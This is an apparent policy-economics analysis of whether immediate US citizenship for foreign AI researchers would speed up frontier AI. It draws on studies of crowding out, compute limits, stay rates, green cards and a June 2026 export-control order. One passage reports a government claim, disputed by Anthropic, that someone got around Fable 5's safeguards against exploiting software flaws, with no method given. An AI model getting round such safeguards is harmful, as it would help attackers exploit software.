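This is better evidence that individual Americans lost out than that American mathematics as a whole gained nothing. The émigrés' papers made up only about 4 percent of the expected total, so a small error in the prediction could hide their entire contribution. In the 2012 version of the calculation, the total was 284 papers a year above the prediction, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Americans also lost more papers than the émigrés wrote, so competition for American jobs is probably not the whole explanation. Borjas and Doran think that competition for space in journals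 also mattered, including from Soviet mathematicians who did not emigrate.

*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) reports crowding out at companies as well, estimating that a company employs about 1.5 fewer other people for each extra H-1B visa it wins in the lottery.

Some teams at frontier labs have few places. Meta's core AI group had about 50 members in September 2025, according to Fortune, and IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'* describes it as small by design. Zuckerberg said that one person who fails to pull their weight there has a "huge negative effect". If Meta kept the group at 50 and replaced ten members with immigrants who were each 20 percent more productive, the group's output would rise by 4 percent. If it added the ten immigrants without replacing anyone, output would rise by 24 percent. The ten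 replaced members would probably find work at other labs, however, so the limit would slow worldwide progress less than it would slow Meta's.

Frontier labs as a whole have been growing quickly, unlike mathematics departments in the 1990s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the labs' total staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Not all of these staff are researchers, but companies growing at that rate can usually hire another researcher without displacing one. Crowding out at a frontier lab would have to come mainly from a shortage of chips or supervisors.

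Extra researchers may also repeat each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents it with an exponent, λ. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, an illustrative value, doubling effort makes progress 41 percent faster.

Exceptional people could still have a large effect even if immigrants crowd out other researchers. Students of the Soviet émigrés did better over their careers than other students at the same universities, and Borjas and Doran think that a few leading Americans who worked with émigrés may have gained too. They also warn against drawing a simple policy conclusion from their results. A lab with 50 places would still benefit greatly from replacing one researcher with a newcomer who was ten times as good.

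### Waiting for chips

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If researchers already spend much of their time waiting for chips, hiring more people mostly makes the wait longer. AI systems can also do a growing share of the work that a new researcher would have done.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the most prominent person to stress computing power in this way. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he says that every team at the company has people whose "productivity is directly tied to how much compute they have", and that dividing it up causes the most intense arguments inside OpenAI. He has called allocating compute "pain and suffering", according to Fortune (2026), which also found that chips are scarce even for researchers at Nvidia, which designs them. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan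 To Win*, he suggested that the lab with the most compute will eventually win, as long as the labs' models keep improving quickly and at roughly the same pace.

That prediction is about which lab will win, and it would be true even if more researchers sped up every lab equally. Labs that are short of chips can also be short of good researchers. Zuckerberg has argued, according to The Information, that even very high pay for the best researchers is "quite small" next to what Meta spends on data centres. A company in that position has a strong reason to hire more of them if it can find them.

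The argument can be made more precise with a standard equation for research, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

When this model is applied to AI, A is the efficiency of the best current algorithms and dA/dt is how quickly it improves. L is research labour, λ allows for duplicated work as before, and β determines how much harder new improvements become to find as A rises. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) replaces labour with research compute in a version of this model. Its main model has no term for researchers, so adding a thousand of them would make no difference to algorithmic progress in the model. The paper justifies this assumption only for the case where compute is the main bottleneck, and it also considers a version that includes human researchers. The evidence for the assumption is mixed.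 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that labour can easily replace compute in one model and hardly at all in another.

Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer another reason to emphasise chips. They estimate that two changes account for 88 percent of the gains in algorithmic efficiency that they measured, on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save proportionally more compute in larger models, so they produced larger gains as labs bought more chips. Part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms therefore came from growth in computing power rather than new discoveries.

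Someone still had to come up with the two ideas, and the next person to have a comparable idea might be an immigrant. But the result suggests that a typical extra researcher would add little, because most researchers in those years were presumably working on the remaining 12 percent.

AI systems now do some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but consider that estimate very likely too high.

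AI agents that do research don't necessarily make people matter less. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and its AI agents do three times as much research as they do. If the number of agents depends on the lab's chips, ten more researchers raise total research labour by only 0.25 percent. If it depends on having people to direct the agents, each new researcher can put more agents to work, and ten more raise the total by 1 percent, the same as without agents.

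The view that chips matter most would be wrong if people remained the scarce input. AI may be unable to do some research tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues mention "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, as a possible example. Once AI could do everything else cheaply, progress would depend on how many people with good taste a lab could find. Better AI would then make each additional researcher with good taste more valuable.

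### What each view depends on

These three arguments compound. If relocation, crowding out and a shortage of chips each halved the policy's effect, only an eighth would remain. In Lawfare, however, Kraus calls talent one of the core drivers of AI progress. Citizenship would speed up development a lot only if many researchers came and none of the three sceptical arguments were close to right.

| View | Quantity on which it depends | Value that would support it |
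|---|---|---|
| The speed-up would be large | Extra researchers who would reach frontier labs, as a share of those already there | High |
| Relocation | Share of the arrivals' work that nobody would have done without the policy | Close to zero |
| Crowding out | Net increase in working researchers for each one who arrives | Close to zero |
| Computing power | Percentage rise in the rate of progress from 1 percent more researchers with the same chips | Close to zero |

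## How many more researchers would come or stay

Immediate citizenship could add researchers to American labs by keeping people who would otherwise leave or attracting people who would otherwise never come. The figures on the first group are fairly good, at least for Chinese researchers. The evidence on the second group is mostly counts of who works where, and a survey of what people said they might do.

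### People who would otherwise leave

The best evidence on departures comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up study for the Carnegie Endowment. The Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank, had randomly selected papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one paper in five, and looked up where their 675 authors had studied and worked. Of these researchers, 100 had a first degree from China and worked at a US institution. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

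Thirteen departures in six years is a little over 2 percent a year. If citizenship had kept all 13, the group would be only 15 percent larger.

The sample is small, so chance alone could put the true share of stayers anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The sample also leaves out engineers who do not publish. Nobody recorded the researchers' immigration status, so some of the 87 probably already had green cards or citizenship, and their decisions show little about how people on temporary visas behave.

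Six years may also be too short to capture returns to China. *China AI Atlas*, a project by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective, puts the usual gap between a doctorate and a return at seven to ten years, so someone who was a doctoral student in 2019 might not return until after 2025. Its sample consists of researchers with Chinese affiliations, so it suggests when people return but cannot show what share do.

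Another count suggests that returning has become more common. AI Domain News' *The Great AI Return* (2026) reports an analysis by The Economist in which the share of NeurIPS authors from China with foreign graduate degrees who went back rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This is compatible with Carnegie's result because The Economist compared different people in the two years and included those who had studied in Britain or Singapore as well as the United States. Still, more researchers might be leaving if citizenship were offered now than if it had been offered in 2019.

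*The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs* (MacGarvie and Kahn, 2020) examines how many of those departures are due to immigration rules, using the limit on green cards for each country. Once demand exceeded that limit, graduates from China and India faced long delays, while graduates of the same American universities from most other countries did not. If Chinese and Indian graduates then became less likely to stay, relative to the others, the delays are a plausible reason. A recession in the United States would not explain the difference, because it would affect every nationality.

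For each extra year of delay, the share of Chinese graduates who stayed fell by 2.1 percentage points. The stay rate was 10.6 points lower for Indian graduates who faced a delay of at least five and a half years. If the rate of decline among Chinese graduates applied, removing a four-year delay would keep about eight more of every 100 graduates.

That estimate is probably too high for leading AI researchers. MacGarvie and Kahn studied people with doctorates across science and engineering, and researchers with well-cited AI papers have a better chance than most of them of qualifying for the EB-1A. Chinese and Indian science also improved as the queues grew, which could have drawn people home anyway, and a comparison with other nationalities does not necessarily remove that effect. For Indians, however, the estimate could be too low today, because it groups six-year waits with waits that last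 most of a career.

In the CSET survey, a third of the AI PhDs who had left the country cited immigration constraints. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that 58 percent cited job opportunities abroad and 57 percent cited family and friends. People could give several reasons, so some who cited immigration constraints would have left even with citizenship.

A third of Carnegie's 13 departures is about four people, and a third of The Economist's 28 percent is about nine in every 100. If half of those four would have left anyway, citizenship would have kept two. It seems reasonable to estimate that citizenship would keep two to nine of every 100 Chinese researchers over several years. The number should be lower for nationalities with short queues and could be higher for Indians.

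The restrictions of the past year might push these figures up, since most of the six years Carnegie covered came before the $100,000 charge and the green card memo. Even before those restrictions, CSET found that 60 percent of non-citizens with US doctorates in AI had significant problems with the American immigration system. Only 12 percent of those who had settled elsewhere reported such problems in their new country.

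### The few who go

When the stay rate is high, citizenship can prevent few departures, but even a few can matter if the people who leave are unusually important. Of Carnegie's ten returnees, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large Chinese technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities.

One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in China and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI in China. Its Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models at a lower cost, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. American startups now build products on Moonshot's models.

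Sheehan and Zhuang describe the reasons for returning as varied and often personal, and they don't claim that visas drove Yang out. He might have gone home to start a company even with a green card. If he had stayed in America, he might have become a professor, as 40 of the 87 who stayed did, or joined a lab that already had many people of his ability. His staying would certainly have been a loss to China, but it is much less clear how much it would have added to the worldwide frontier, since Moonshot's models came close to the best ones without overtaking them.

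Researchers disagree about whether the best scientists are the most likely to leave. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper on Chinese scientists in the United States, which found that over the two decades to 2022 the strongest scientists came to be likelier to go home than weaker ones, by a margin of about 3 percentage points. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that leading scientists are less likely to move back, apart from celebrity cases, and that those who do may become less productive on average.

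Three points is a small gap, and both accounts cover science in general. Both may be right about productivity, because a returnee could publish less and still raise China's total output by helping colleagues. The working paper found that the quality of Chinese scientists' work, measured by citations, rose about 8 percent in the year they collaborated with a returnee and about 15 percent three years later. If citizenship kept such a researcher in America, colleagues in China would lose that help, so worldwide research would gain less than the American lead would.

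Data on DeepSeek's researchers make it easy to overstate the importance of returnees. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Among those who had moved internationally, 70 percent ended up in China. This is not a return rate, because a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will include many who live in China and leave out nearly everyone who stayed in America to work for Google.

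Of the 271 authors whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. A citizenship offer to foreign students in the United States would have reached none of them. Johnston and Zegart also found that longer stays in the United States did not predict who remained there, but only 13 of the authors had spent five years or more in the country, so this is weak evidence about whether time there makes people more likely to stay.

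### People who would otherwise never come

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the Paulson Institute's in-house research group MacroPolo, repeated the 2019 count with authors from NeurIPS 2022. The share working at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share of leading researchers working outside their home country also fell, from 55 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022.

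MacroPolo's breakdown by origin suggests that these figures don't mean Chinese researchers had stopped coming to America. In 2019, 27 percent of the authors at US institutions had a first degree from China and 31 percent had one from the United States. In 2022 the two groups together made up 75 percent, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share at 38 percent. Multiplying these percentages by US institutions' share of the whole conference gives the following estimates.

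| Authors, as a percentage of everyone in the sample | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In the US, first degree from China | 16 | 16 |
| In the US, first degree from the US | 18 | 16 |
| In the US, first degree from elsewhere | 25 | 11 |
| In China, any origin | 11 | 28 |

The Chinese share of the conference grew because many more researchers were working in China. The number of Chinese-educated researchers in America grew too. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, and papers had more authors, so a 16 percent share of the conference was more than twice as many people in 2022 as in 2019. America lost share among researchers from everywhere else, including India and Europe, whose number at US institutions stayed roughly flat while the field more than doubled.

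The estimates have a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole conference in each year, and a wider one for smaller groups, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. The fall from 25 to 11 is probably too large to be chance, but a modest change in the Chinese figure could have gone unnoticed. Travel restrictions during the pandemic may explain some of the fall. Some researchers also had better options at home by then. Nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India by 2022.

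According to a newer count by The Economist, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers presenting at the 2025 conference had started out in China, and 37 percent of leading researchers now work there. Nearly 70 percent of those with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China. City AM calls this more than double the 2019 share, but it is slightly less than double Carnegie's figure for that year, 37 percent. If half of the presenters came from China and about 30 percent of those were abroad, Chinese-educated researchers outside China made up about 15 percent of the conference. Some of them were in Britain, Singapore or elsewhere, so the share in America had probably fallen below 16 percent by then.

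About three fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees also went to graduate school in China. To recruit them, the United States would have to attract students in their early twenties, before most have published anything, or persuade established researchers to move later. A promise of citizenship might help with either, but counts of conference authors cannot show how much it would help.

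In September and October 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers, most of whom had recently published at the leading conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 completed the survey. Respondents named the countries they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58 percent named the United States. The next most common choices were Britain, at 35 percent, and Canada, at 28 percent.

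Many researchers abroad, then, would at least consider a move. But a one in four chance is a low threshold, and saying you might move is easier than moving. The survey also predates the pandemic and the restrictions of the past year. Only 21 respondents lived in China, so the 58 percent mostly describes researchers in Europe and other rich countries, and it can't show how researchers in China would respond to a citizenship offer.

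The survey also didn't test what an easier visa would do. It asked people which factors mattered in deciding whether to move, and they could choose several. Professional opportunities came first, with 91 percent, followed by lifestyle and culture with 79 percent, the political climate with 66 percent and personal relations with 60 percent. Forty-seven percent chose ease of immigration or incentives offered by the destination. Someone who chose all five might still not move if only the visa improved.

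Immigration trouble mattered more to foreigners already living in the United States. Among respondents there whose first degree came from another country, 40 percent said current immigration difficulties affected their thinking about moving, compared with 14 percent in Switzerland. This fits CSET's finding that immigration problems were a serious reason for leaving, though seldom the only one.

### What citizenship cannot remove

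American citizenship would not bring a researcher closer to ageing parents in Shanghai, and it would change professional opportunities only indirectly. Those opportunities used to be much better in America for Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang note that five or ten years ago, China had few places to work at the forefront of AI. Now Chinese researchers can train frontier models there, in their own language.

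American pay is still higher, with Silicon Valley packages often two or three times those at large Chinese technology companies, according to Skillen's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. Researchers she quotes also mention the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers many Asians face in reaching senior posts in America, but they complain of bureaucracy and political constraints in Chinese universities as well. Chinese recruiters are trying to match American pay. Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes Beijing headhunters approaching Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI.

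Suspicion is another reason to leave, and naturalisation may not end it. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Engineers and researchers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had searched their electronic devices or those of friends. A citizen has stronger legal protection than a visa holder, and officials cannot refuse to renew a passport as easily as a visa, but colleagues and investigators may be just as wary of a researcher who has naturalised.

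China also controls who may leave. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives to avoid trips to the United States, partly for fear that American companies would poach them (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) attributes the measures to the Exit-Entry Administration, part of the Ministry of Public Security, and lists founders, elite researchers, top engineers and senior executives among those affected.

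Investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 limit companies' ability to send technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Chinese researchers therefore cannot count on leaving through a transfer to a foreign office.

These controls apply to the people whose move would add most to the American lead, such as Leila in the version of her case where she works at a Beijing frontier lab. If officials refuse her permission to travel, an offer of citizenship can't help her until they let her leave. The offer could even prompt officials to refuse more people. The reported rules cover company staff, so students and recent graduates may still be able to leave, but most of them haven't yet proven themselves at a frontier lab.

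The effect on worldwide progress is much smaller, because Leila would carry on with her research in Beijing.

### A rough range

Suppose US institutions have 100 top-tier researchers. If the 2022 proportions still held, 63 of them would have a foreign first degree. China would have about 67 top-tier researchers, and the rest of the world about 71.

If citizenship kept 2% to 9% of the foreign researchers who would otherwise leave, the United States would retain between one and six of the 63. The upper figure is generous because it rests on the assumption that Europeans face immigration queues as long as those for Chinese applicants.

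If 58 percent of the 71 people outside both countries, or 41 people, each had a one in four chance of moving within three years, about ten would come without any new policy. Citizenship might raise that by a quarter to a half, adding three to five people, but this is a guess because no one has surveyed researchers abroad about the offer. Perhaps zero to three more would come from China with the exit controls in place.

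Together these give 4 to 14 extra researchers for every 100 already in the United States, after three to six years. About 7 seems most likely, since reaching the top of the range would require everything to go well at once. The number would be higher if current restrictions drive many more people out, and lower if Chinese and Indian labs keep improving.

Few of the extra researchers would go straight to a frontier lab. Of Carnegie's 87 stayers, 41 worked for companies, ranging from Google to small startups, and nearly as many were professors. Almost everyone in these samples was already doing AI research, so a 7 percent increase in researchers in America would mean a much smaller percentage increase worldwide. The samples would miss someone like Leila at the London bank, who had published nothing on AI but might take up AI research if it brought her citizenship.

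## What secure status changes for researchers already employed

Many of the people who would receive immediate citizenship already work at American labs on temporary visas. Giving them secure status would not add researchers to those labs, so it could speed up frontier AI only if they moved to more useful jobs or got more done in their current ones. Economists have studied how permanent residency affects temporary workers, mostly by looking at pay and job changes. An order of June 2026 also raised the possibility that a researcher's status could determine whether they may use their own lab's best models.

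### The Chinese Student Protection Act

The closest natural experiment began with the Chinese government's attack on protesters around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order in April 1990 that let Chinese students in America stay and work until January 1994, to protect them from persecution at home. Congress went further with the Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992. From July 1993, Chinese nationals who had been in the United States at some point between 5 June 1989 and 11 April 1990 could exchange a temporary visa for a green card, and more than 80,000 people did.

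In *The Effects of Green Cards on the Wages and Innovations*, the economist Xiaohuan Lan used the act to study how a green card affects people with new doctorates in science and engineering. Comparing green card holders with visa holders would normally be misleading, because employers choose whom to sponsor. But the act granted green cards regardless of talent or employers' opinions. Nobody could have come to America to take advantage of it either, because the qualifying period had ended two years before anyone proposed the law.

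Lan compared Chinese students who finished their doctorates between 1993 and 1996, most of whom qualified, with those who finished between 1997 and 2000, most of whom had arrived too late. At graduation, 66 percent of the earlier group had a green card, compared with 29 percent of the later group. The earlier group had also been working longer by 2001, when a federal survey asked about their careers, so they would have earned more anyway. To allow for this, Lan subtracted the same gap between earlier and later graduates born in the United States, a method called difference-in-differences.

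| In 2001 | Chinese, 1993–96 graduates | Chinese, 1997–2000 graduates | US-born, 1993–96 graduates | US-born, 1997–2000 graduates | Lan's estimate of the act's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average salary | $79,910 | $63,637 | $69,124 | $59,001 | +9% |
| Working in academia | 22.3% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 47.9% | −7 points |
| Articles published since 1995 | 3.87 | 4.82 | 4.84 | 4.44 | −1.1 |
| Granted a patent since 1995 | 22.1% | 10.6% | 12.8% | 7.5% | +8 points |

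The estimates in the last column adjust for differences between the groups, such as research field, doctoral programme and age, so they don't exactly match figures calculated directly from the averages.

The rise in earnings and the changes in articles and patents held up when Lan used immigrants from other countries as the comparison group instead of Americans, but the move out of academia was no longer statistically significant. Lan attributes this to more of the other immigrants staying in America by the late 1990s, which changed who was in that comparison group. This may well be right, but the evidence for a move out of academia is still weaker than the evidence for higher pay.

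The patent result also depends on how one adjusts for the extra years the earlier graduates had to get a patent. Among US-born graduates, those years made the share with a patent 1.7 times as high in the earlier group as in the later one. If the share among Chinese graduates had differed by the same proportion, it would have been 18 percent in the earlier group without the act. It was actually 22 percent, so by this method the act added about four percentage points, half of Lan's estimate.

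Lan's comparison of the act with the 1990 executive order separates the effect of secure status from that of permission to work. The order let Chinese graduates take a job, but only until 1994. Those who graduated under it were as likely as before to take a postdoctoral post, a temporary and badly paid research job, usually at a university. Those who graduated after the act had promised them green cards were eight percentage points less likely to take one. Temporary permission to work evidently had little effect on employers' or graduates' decisions.

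### From universities to frontier labs

If Lan's figure applied to AI, for every 100 foreign researchers who received a green card on graduation, perhaps seven more would leave academia for a company or the government. The number could be higher, because 29 percent of Lan's later group had green cards anyway. Visa rules also favor university jobs more strongly than they did for most of the 1990s. The H-1B limit first excluded applicants in 1997, and universities have been exempt from it since about 2001.

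The record in computer science is a reason to expect fewer. The act worked partly by getting people out of postdoctoral posts, and not many computer scientists were stuck in them. Among computer science graduates of the 1990s, 19 percent of those on temporary visas became postdocs, compared with 13 percent of citizens and permanent residents. In plant science the figures were 82 and 38 percent. Even then, computer scientists on temporary visas could usually find a company to sponsor them.

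Some of those who left universities would join frontier labs, where they would have far more computing power and work directly on the best models. But the labs already learn from what university researchers publish. Suppose a professor's papers are worth 30 units of research a year to every frontier lab, and she would produce 100 units as an employee. If she joins the leading lab and stops publishing, the frontier gains 70 units. If she joins the third-place lab instead, the leader loses 30 units and the frontier may slow slightly. She would also stop teaching students the labs hoped to hire a few years later.

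But changing sector accounts for little of what Lan found. Academics at the time published about three more articles each than people in government or industry, and were 12 percentage points less likely to have a patent. Moving seven people in 100 out of academia would therefore raise the share with a patent by less than one point and reduce publications by about 0.2 articles per person. Lan estimates a rise of eight points and a fall of 1.1 articles. Either the act also changed what people did within companies and universities, or something besides green cards affected the results. Because patents rose while articles fell, the results can't show whether the graduates did more research in total.

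Lan also studied people who were just starting out, and calls the effect on those who have worked for several years "unclear". A green card would free them from their sponsor too, but by then they have skills and knowledge that are worth most in their current job. Many of the foreign researchers at frontier labs are in this position. They already work in the right sector, so secure status could only move them from one company to another.

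### Changing employers

Workers change jobs much more once they become permanent residents. *The Labor Market Return to Permanent Residency* (Kroft, Norwich and colleagues, 2026) is an event study that uses Canadian records from 2004 to 2014 to track temporary foreign workers before and after they gained permanent residence. Their visas had effectively tied them to one employer. Once they became permanent residents, their job-switching rate rose immediately by 21.7 percentage points and stayed high. Three years later their earnings were 5.7 percent higher as a result.

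A similar "job lock" exists in the United States. *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings* (Wang 2021) found that skilled workers began changing jobs more often as soon as they received a green card, mostly making moves they had put off while their employer sponsored them. Job lock lowered men's earnings by 4.7 percent, and employers kept a surplus of 2 percent after paying the extra costs of hiring a foreigner. On a salary of $500,000, the worker would lose roughly $23,500 a year, and the employer would gain about $10,000.

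That money is mostly a transfer between the researcher and the lab. If a researcher with a new green card threatens to leave, gets a 5 percent raise and keeps doing the same work, AI progress does not speed up. The raise would reflect greater research output only if it came from doing better work, for example after joining a team that made more use of the person's skills.

In Canada, about 56 percent of the gain in earnings came from moving to companies that pay everyone more. These companies may use people's skills better, or they may just pay more for the same work. Under the very favourable assumption that the whole 5.7 percent gain was extra output and that 30 percent of a lab's researchers achieved it, the lab's research would rise by 1.7 percent.

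The figure for a frontier lab is probably well below that. The Canadian gains were larger for low-skilled workers and for people from low-income countries. In the model that Kroft and colleagues built to explain their results, temporary workers receive no outside offers, whereas Meta and OpenAI are trying to hire researchers from each other. A frontier lab can also easily afford the paperwork for hiring another company's H-1B worker.

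There is also little sign that employers take advantage of foreign PhDs when they hire them. Roach and Skrentny (2021) surveyed 1,597 people from leading American universities who had gone into industrial research. They found no significant difference in starting pay between US citizens and foreigners on temporary visas with similar qualifications and jobs. H-1B holders and citizens both worked about 47 hours a week. This suggests that the typical foreign PhD in industry isn't stuck in a bad job that citizenship would let them escape, though starting pay doesn't show what happens later, when an employee would normally use another offer to ask for a raise. After at least three years of work, 68 percent of the foreigners had received or been sponsored for permanent residence, although for Indians and Chinese sponsorship may still mean a long wait.

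Moves between labs add no researchers to the field, but people take ideas with them, and someone who brings a good idea to the leading lab improves the best model. More mobility could therefore speed up frontier development a little even if nobody became more productive, but none of these studies measures that effect.

Secure status might also save time. A hypothetical researcher who loses one working week a year to visa applications and trips to consulates would get about 2 percent more done without them.

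### Startups

Green card queues seem to keep some researchers at large companies. Diethorn (2023), in *Green Card Quotas and the Misallocation of Talent*, studied the period after October 2005, when demand for EB-2 green cards first exceeded the limits for China and India. An applicant whose employer closed during the wait had to find another sponsor and start again. Since many startups close within five or ten years, a long queue made it riskier to join one.

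Among STEM PhDs who worked in American industry, Diethorn compared those who faced the new delays with those who did not. The delays reduced the share who worked at a startup in the first ten years of their careers by 7.2 percentage points, or 42 percent. Among Chinese graduates the reduction was 9.2 points, and each additional year of delay accounted for 1.7 points.

An earlier survey by Roach and Skrentny, which Diethorn cites, supports the same conclusion. Foreign PhDs were as likely as Americans to apply to startups and to get offers from them, but half as likely to accept. Preferences and pay therefore don't explain much of the difference.

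Two findings count against a strong effect in AI, though. Indian graduates faced longer queues than Chinese graduates, yet they didn't become less likely to join startups. Diethorn thinks they responded in other ways, such as qualifying for the faster EB-1 category or seeking permanent residence in Canada, and good AI researchers can often do the same. MacGarvie and Kahn, who use the same delays in their work on departures, found no significant effect on small startups. Everyone in Diethorn's sample had graduated by 2010, and the rules have since softened. From 2017, applicants whose employer closed could keep their place in the queue if they found a new sponsor within 60 days.

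This diversion may reduce innovation in the economy as a whole, as advocates of secure status often argue, but it could speed up frontier AI development. Training a frontier model is so expensive that most AI startups build products on other companies' models. Few applicants today would worry that OpenAI or Anthropic, once startups themselves, might close before a green card arrived. If the queues now help these companies keep researchers who would rather join a startup, immediate citizenship would allow some of those researchers to leave. Frontier development would lose their work in the short run, but it would gain in the long run if one of them helped build a new frontier lab or made a discovery at a small company that a large one would have overlooked.

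### The export-control order of June 2026

A researcher on an H-1B can normally do the same work at a frontier lab as a citizen, but for a brief period starting on 12 June 2026, those at Anthropic could not.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence to export or transfer its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied to any destination and to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the letter as quoted by NewsTimes (2026). It included "deemed exports". US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so a lab could need a licence to let its own foreign employee in San Francisco use a model.

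The government was concerned that someone had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which were meant to stop people from using the model to find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed this, saying the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online.

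On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign staff had therefore lacked a licence to use Mythos 5 for 14 days and Fable 5 for 18.

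### Who counted as a foreign person

Anthropic's statement said that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". Legally, that category excludes green card holders, though many readers took it to mean everyone who was not an American citizen. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the order used the definition in section 772.1 of the export regulations, and describes that definition as leaving out citizens and "lawful residents". The second term is slightly too broad, because H-1B holders also reside in the country lawfully. The underlying statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, specifies lawful *permanent* residents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, which is Commerce Department guidance, likewise exempts anyone with a green card.

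A green card was therefore enough for a researcher to stop counting as a foreign person, and citizenship would have added nothing. An approved petition alone did not change a researcher's status. An Indian researcher who had waited ten years in the EB-2 queue was still a foreign person, while a French colleague who had joined the queue much later might already have had a green card.

Some newspapers listed Anthropic staff who might have lost access, but the lists were a poor guide to who actually had. Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* chose two executives for their Indian origin, which does not establish their legal status. It also named Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, as someone the order could shut out, while noting that he had "EB-1 visa status", meaning a green card. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* contradicted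 its own headline by explaining that Karpathy's green card exempted him. Anthropic declined to confirm any individual's status. Nobody outside the company and the government knows how many Anthropic researchers the order affected, but a count based on birthplace or nationality would almost certainly be too high.

American citizenship would not have been enough for Leila while she still worked in London. The order covered any destination worldwide, so sending the model to London would still have been an export. She would also have needed to move to San Francisco.

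### What secure status would be worth under such rules

Barring foreign researchers from the best models would hurt a lab much more than slow paperwork does. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are foreign persons, and a restricted model is essential for half of their work. The lab would lose 15 percent of its research while they were barred from the model, and secure status for all 300 would prevent that loss. Without a ban, if secure status made the same people 2 percent more productive by sparing them visa trouble, the lab would gain 0.6 percent. The benefit of secure status would therefore be 25 times as large during a ban.

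The strength of this argument for immediate citizenship depends on how likely another order is and how long it would last. If there were a one in ten chance each year of a year-long ban, the expected benefit in this example would be 1.5 percent a year. If there were a two-week ban every year, the benefit would be about 0.6 percent. Both figures are high estimates, because labs could reduce the loss by giving foreign staff other work.

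Another order is possible. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) point out that the June settlement applied to only two models and that any lab's future models could face the same treatment. They cite a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered keeping foreign employees at American labs away from frontier models, until the industry objected. The Commerce Department can also act quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to.

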